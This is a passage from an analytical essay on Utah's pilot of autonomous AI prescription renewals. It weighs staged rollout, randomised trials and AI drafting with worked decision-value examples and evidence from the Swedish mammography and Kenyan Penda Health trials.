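Suppose, for illustration, that nonadherence causes 50,000 deaths a year and late renewals account for 2% of them, or 1,000. If an AI service reaches a tenth of the affected patients and prevents half of those deaths, it saves 50 people a year. If late renewals account for 10%, it saves 250. Either result would be worthwhile, but both are tiny compared with 125,000. The fivefold difference between them depends on the share of deaths caused by late renewals, and neither Doctronic nor the state has supported a figure for that share with evidence.

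Saving physicians' time is a more certain benefit in the long run, but the pilot has saved little so far. At five minutes each, the fewer than 600 completed renewals would have taken physicians less than 50 hours over nine months, and in phase one a physician reviewed each of them anyway. Large savings require autonomous renewals, so they will come only when the pre-release review ends. Patients can benefit sooner, because someone without a doctor gets the medicine whether or not a Doctronic physician checks the request first.

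### What carries over to harder tasks

The first and third premises are in tension, because a simpler renewal is a safer place to start but shows less about diagnosis. Doctronic's proposal says that requests "follow a routine pattern", yet Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, quote the company's description of the system as a "comprehensive medical assessment" that "mirrors" a licensed physician's decision-making. If a renewal needs a comprehensive assessment, it is a less obvious place to start, and if it doesn't, success with renewals is little evidence that the AI can perform one.

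Pavelle has already named possible next steps, telling Managed Healthcare Executive that some prescriptions other than renewals, such as those for strep throat and recurrent urinary tract infections, are also low-risk and follow a protocol. The table lists what a renewal pilot could and could not show about prescribing for a urinary infection. These judgements are inferences from how that task differs from renewal.

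| Lesson from renewals | Does it carry over to diagnosing a urinary infection? |
|---|---|
| How to log decisions, draw samples and spot a sudden change | Mostly, though reviewers need new criteria for a wrong decision |
| How pharmacists and patients report a problem, and who investigates | Yes |
| How many cases a physician can review before attention fades | Partly, because a diagnosis takes longer to check |
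| How completely patients answer a chatbot's questions | Partly, because a patient with new symptoms may not know which ones matter |
| How often the AI makes the wrong decision | Very little |

The last row matters most for the patient's safety. A renewal system starts from an existing prescription and checks for reasons not to continue it. If 96% of requests are suitable, a program that always approves is right 96% of the time. Diagnosis has no such default, because a patient with pain when urinating may have a simple bladder infection, a kidney infection, a sexually transmitted infection or something else, and the system has to ask the questions that distinguish them.

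An AI's score on one task doesn't show how well it does on another, even within the same visits. In Doctronic's own urgent-care study, the AI's treatment recommendations matched the clinicians' much more often than its diagnoses did. This may be because many diagnoses lead to the same treatment. Patients with a cold or mild sinusitis, for example, may both be told to rest. A high treatment score can therefore hide mistaken diagnoses, some of which would matter in other patients.

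Saag likes renewals as a first step but doesn't expect them to lead quickly to fully autonomous care. Renewals are "highly algorithmic", whereas most medical decisions require judgement about new symptoms and changing conditions. Saag would extend AI prescribing only to other low-risk tasks with clear rules, perhaps treating simple urinary and yeast infections.

Trust may carry over from one task to another when it shouldn't. Physicians who have watched an AI system correctly approve a thousand statin prescriptions may trust it when it starts to diagnose, although its record with statins gives them little reason to. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the set-up that led radiologists to follow wrong suggestions included ten correct ones. Lawmakers and patients could make the same mistake.

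A supporter can reply that each harder task will have its own gate, so nobody has to assume that accuracy carries over from easier ones. That is a good reply, but it reduces the role of renewals to providing the logs, reporting channels and experienced reviewers that later tasks need. These could also come from work on another task, including the hard task itself under close supervision. Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, did roughly that. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), it first used decision trees for common conditions, then an early language-model assistant, and then a version designed to intervene at important moments without causing alert fatigue. Its staff learned how to fit the tool into consultations by using the earlier tools there.

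### Whether someone will stop a bad system

Stages are useful only if their results can change what happens next. In an invented example, a new system has a 0.8 probability of being good, which would make full use worth +100, and a 0.2 probability of being bad, which would make full use worth −300. Introducing it everywhere at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = +20 on average.

Now suppose the state first runs a pilot with 5% of patients. If the system is good, the delay lowers its value by 10, to 90. If it is bad and the pilot reveals that, only the pilot's patients are affected, so the loss is 5% of 300, or 15.

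| | If good (80%) | If bad (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Pilot that exposes every bad system | +90 | −15 | +69 |
| Pilot that exposes half of bad systems | +90 | −157.5 | +40.5 |
| Pilot after which a bad system always expands | +90 | −300 | +12 |

With these numbers, a pilot is worth 12 + 57 × the share of bad systems that it stops, so it beats immediate full use if it stops more than about 14% of them. Stopping every bad system more than triples the value of the technology compared with immediate full use. A pilot that stops none is worse than immediate full use, because it delays the good systems and still lets the bad ones through.

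That standard may be hard to meet if the pilot relies on counting injuries. A system that injures one patient in 500 has only a 39% chance of injuring anyone in 250 cases. If people notice half of the injuries, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 22%, and the pilot is worth about +25. Counting unsafe decisions as well as injuries would make the pilot considerably more likely to detect a problem.

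The comparison changes if nobody would have allowed full use without a pilot. Suppose the chance that the system is good is 0.7 instead of 0.8. Full use at once is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so a careful regulator would refuse it, and the system comes into use only because of the pilot. If a bad system always expands afterwards, the pilot is worth −27, and it has to stop almost a third of bad systems to be better than doing nothing. Critics fear this situation in Utah, where a proposal to let AI prescribe throughout the state without a trial would probably have failed.

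Mello ended her assessment with this worry. She compared the pilot to a camel's nose in the tent and said someone should be "firmly holding the reins when the camel emerges", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She credited the state for physician review of the early cases, automatic escalation, limits on the use of patients' data and the rule that patients must know they are talking to an AI. But in March she found little evidence from before the launch, and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own results. The state has since published some results and recruited outside clinicians to check the data, which partly addresses her criticisms.

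Bressman sees a general pattern in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and "deploy first while promising to study performance later". Such a company has investors, customers and staff who depend on expansion. Officials who approved the pilot may find it hard to admit that it failed. Any of these people could read an ambiguous result favourably without having bad intentions.

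Utah's record is mixed. The state removed flecainide from the formulary, and Doctronic was still in phase one in August, so the pilot has not expanded on a fixed timetable. But removing one medicine is much easier than ending a programme, and the state approved new kinds of pilots in the meantime. Each agreement expires unless the state extends it, which is useful because officials have to decide whether to continue, although they could still extend a mediocre pilot out of habit.

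Pilots can also fail by never ending. Bilal Mateen, one of the leaders of the Penda trial, told GeekWire (*PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*) that most tools meant to help with diagnosis get stuck in the pilot phase without proving their value. In the example, a good system that only ever reaches 5% of patients is worth about +5 instead of +90. Strict gates can also lose value by stopping good systems. If the perfect pilot in the table wrongly stopped one good system in ten, its value would fall from 69 to about 62, still far better than full use at once.

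### Starting where AI helps most

The fifth premise compares staged adoption with other plans. One rival plan is to start with the tasks where AI could help most and researchers can test it best, even if those tasks are hard. Breast cancer screening is the best example. The stakes are high because a missed cancer can kill, but the images have a standard format and researchers can later find out which women had cancer.

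*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Without AI |
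|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings or within two years, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main outcome, because these are cancers that screening failed to catch. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they did. AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

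The trial is strong evidence that AI can be introduced safely into a high-stakes task without first being proven on clerical work. It also shows how long good testing takes. The researchers enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, then had to wait for cancers to appear, and published the results in January 2026. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI can diagnose alone. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because the software it tested was built to read mammograms.

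Penda Health has tested a language model tool, AI Consult, that checks clinical officers' notes and warns them about possible mistakes. These officers see patients on their own after a three-year diploma. In one case reported by Michigan Public (2026), an officer credited the tool with prompting a check that revealed an infant's heart defect, which she thought she would have missed on any other day. The first study, from July 2025, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

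In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

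The adjustment reversed the direction of the result. A plausible explanation is that the split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages are misleading. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial couldn't confirm it.

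The experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But their use of antibiotics and malaria drugs didn't measurably improve, and neither did their care for high blood pressure or malnutrition, possibly because they often didn't follow the advice. In 1,000 cases with the most serious kind of alert, the experts rated about 92% of the AI's advice as safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts considered the officers' decision to follow or depart from the advice justified in 28.4% of cases.

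About 4% of the advice in those alerts was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but reviewers didn't attribute any of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the study to the tool. It cost four cents per patient, and the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. GPT-4o is old, and a newer model might do better, though it wouldn't help much if officers ignored its advice. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes the researchers' caution that whether the results apply in richer countries still needs to be tested.

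In the two Penda studies, fewer documented errors did not lead to a proven improvement in patients' health, so high agreement with physicians in Utah may not lead to one either. The studies also show that a rigorous test can be quick. The researchers enrolled almost 9,700 patients in 12 weeks and used a control group, while Doctronic received 2,317 requests in nine months and had no control group.

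The rival plan also has a weakness, because nobody knows in advance where AI will help most. In Kenyan primary care, the benefit to patients was modest at best, even though the setting looked ideal because clinical officers often make complicated decisions without a senior colleague to consult. Both trials also kept a clinician in charge, so they support using AI for a hard task with little autonomy, while Utah is moving towards an easier task with much more autonomy. A health system could reasonably do both, and the trials give no reason to think that one has to come first.

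### Waiting for randomised trials

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, agrees with Utah's medical licensing board that the state should suspend AI renewals until they have been studied further. Bressman would require something similar to a medical licence, with tests of competence before an AI system treats patients. He doesn't think exam questions are enough, because models that do well on them can still invent facts, flatter users or give inconsistent answers in practice.

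The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that it can't learn how AI renewals work in the real world without letting people use them. It also points out that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. These are good reasons not to wait indefinitely, but they aren't good reasons to reject a trial. In a randomised trial, half of the patients would use the AI and the others would renew in the ordinary way, so the control group would keep its current access to care.

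Such a trial could be fairly small if it measured missed medication instead of deaths. Suppose patients go without their medicine for an average of eight days a year, with a standard deviation of 20 days, and the AI service reduces the average by two days. About 1,600 patients in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would get the data from dispensing records.

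The earlier example also shows when a slower test is worthwhile. A quick pilot that exposes half of bad systems is worth +40.5. Suppose a randomised trial exposes all of them and involves the same 5% of patients, but the longer delay reduces a good system's value by 30 instead of 10. The trial is then worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 15 = +53. It remains the better choice until the loss from delay reaches about 46, nearly half the good system's value. A year's delay is unlikely to cause that large a loss for a service whose benefit to most patients is convenience.

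### Keeping AI to drafting

The most cautious plan that still uses AI would let it prepare summaries and recommendations but never act on them. A physician would decide every case, and an injured patient would know whom to hold responsible. The mammography trial shows that AI can be valuable when clinicians make the final decision.

PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) divides clinical AI into four levels: assistive, semi-autonomous, autonomous under supervision, and fully autonomous. Most products on the market are at the first two levels. PHTI argues against stopping there because it believes that realising AI's full value requires progress towards the other two.

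If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review of a renewal costs $12.50, about three times what Doctronic charges for the whole renewal. Somebody has to pay the difference for as long as physicians check every request. Faster reviews would cost less, but a physician who approves drafts at a glance provides little protection. In Biro's simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the drafts with planted errors even though they knew the decision was theirs.

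Drafting is therefore less safe than it sounds, and it costs more than autonomy. Whether the review is worth the money depends on the medicine. A mistake with apixaban can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding, so $12.50 for five minutes of a physician's review may be good value, provided that the physician has the patient's latest kidney test results. The same review is probably not worth $12.50 for an antihistamine.
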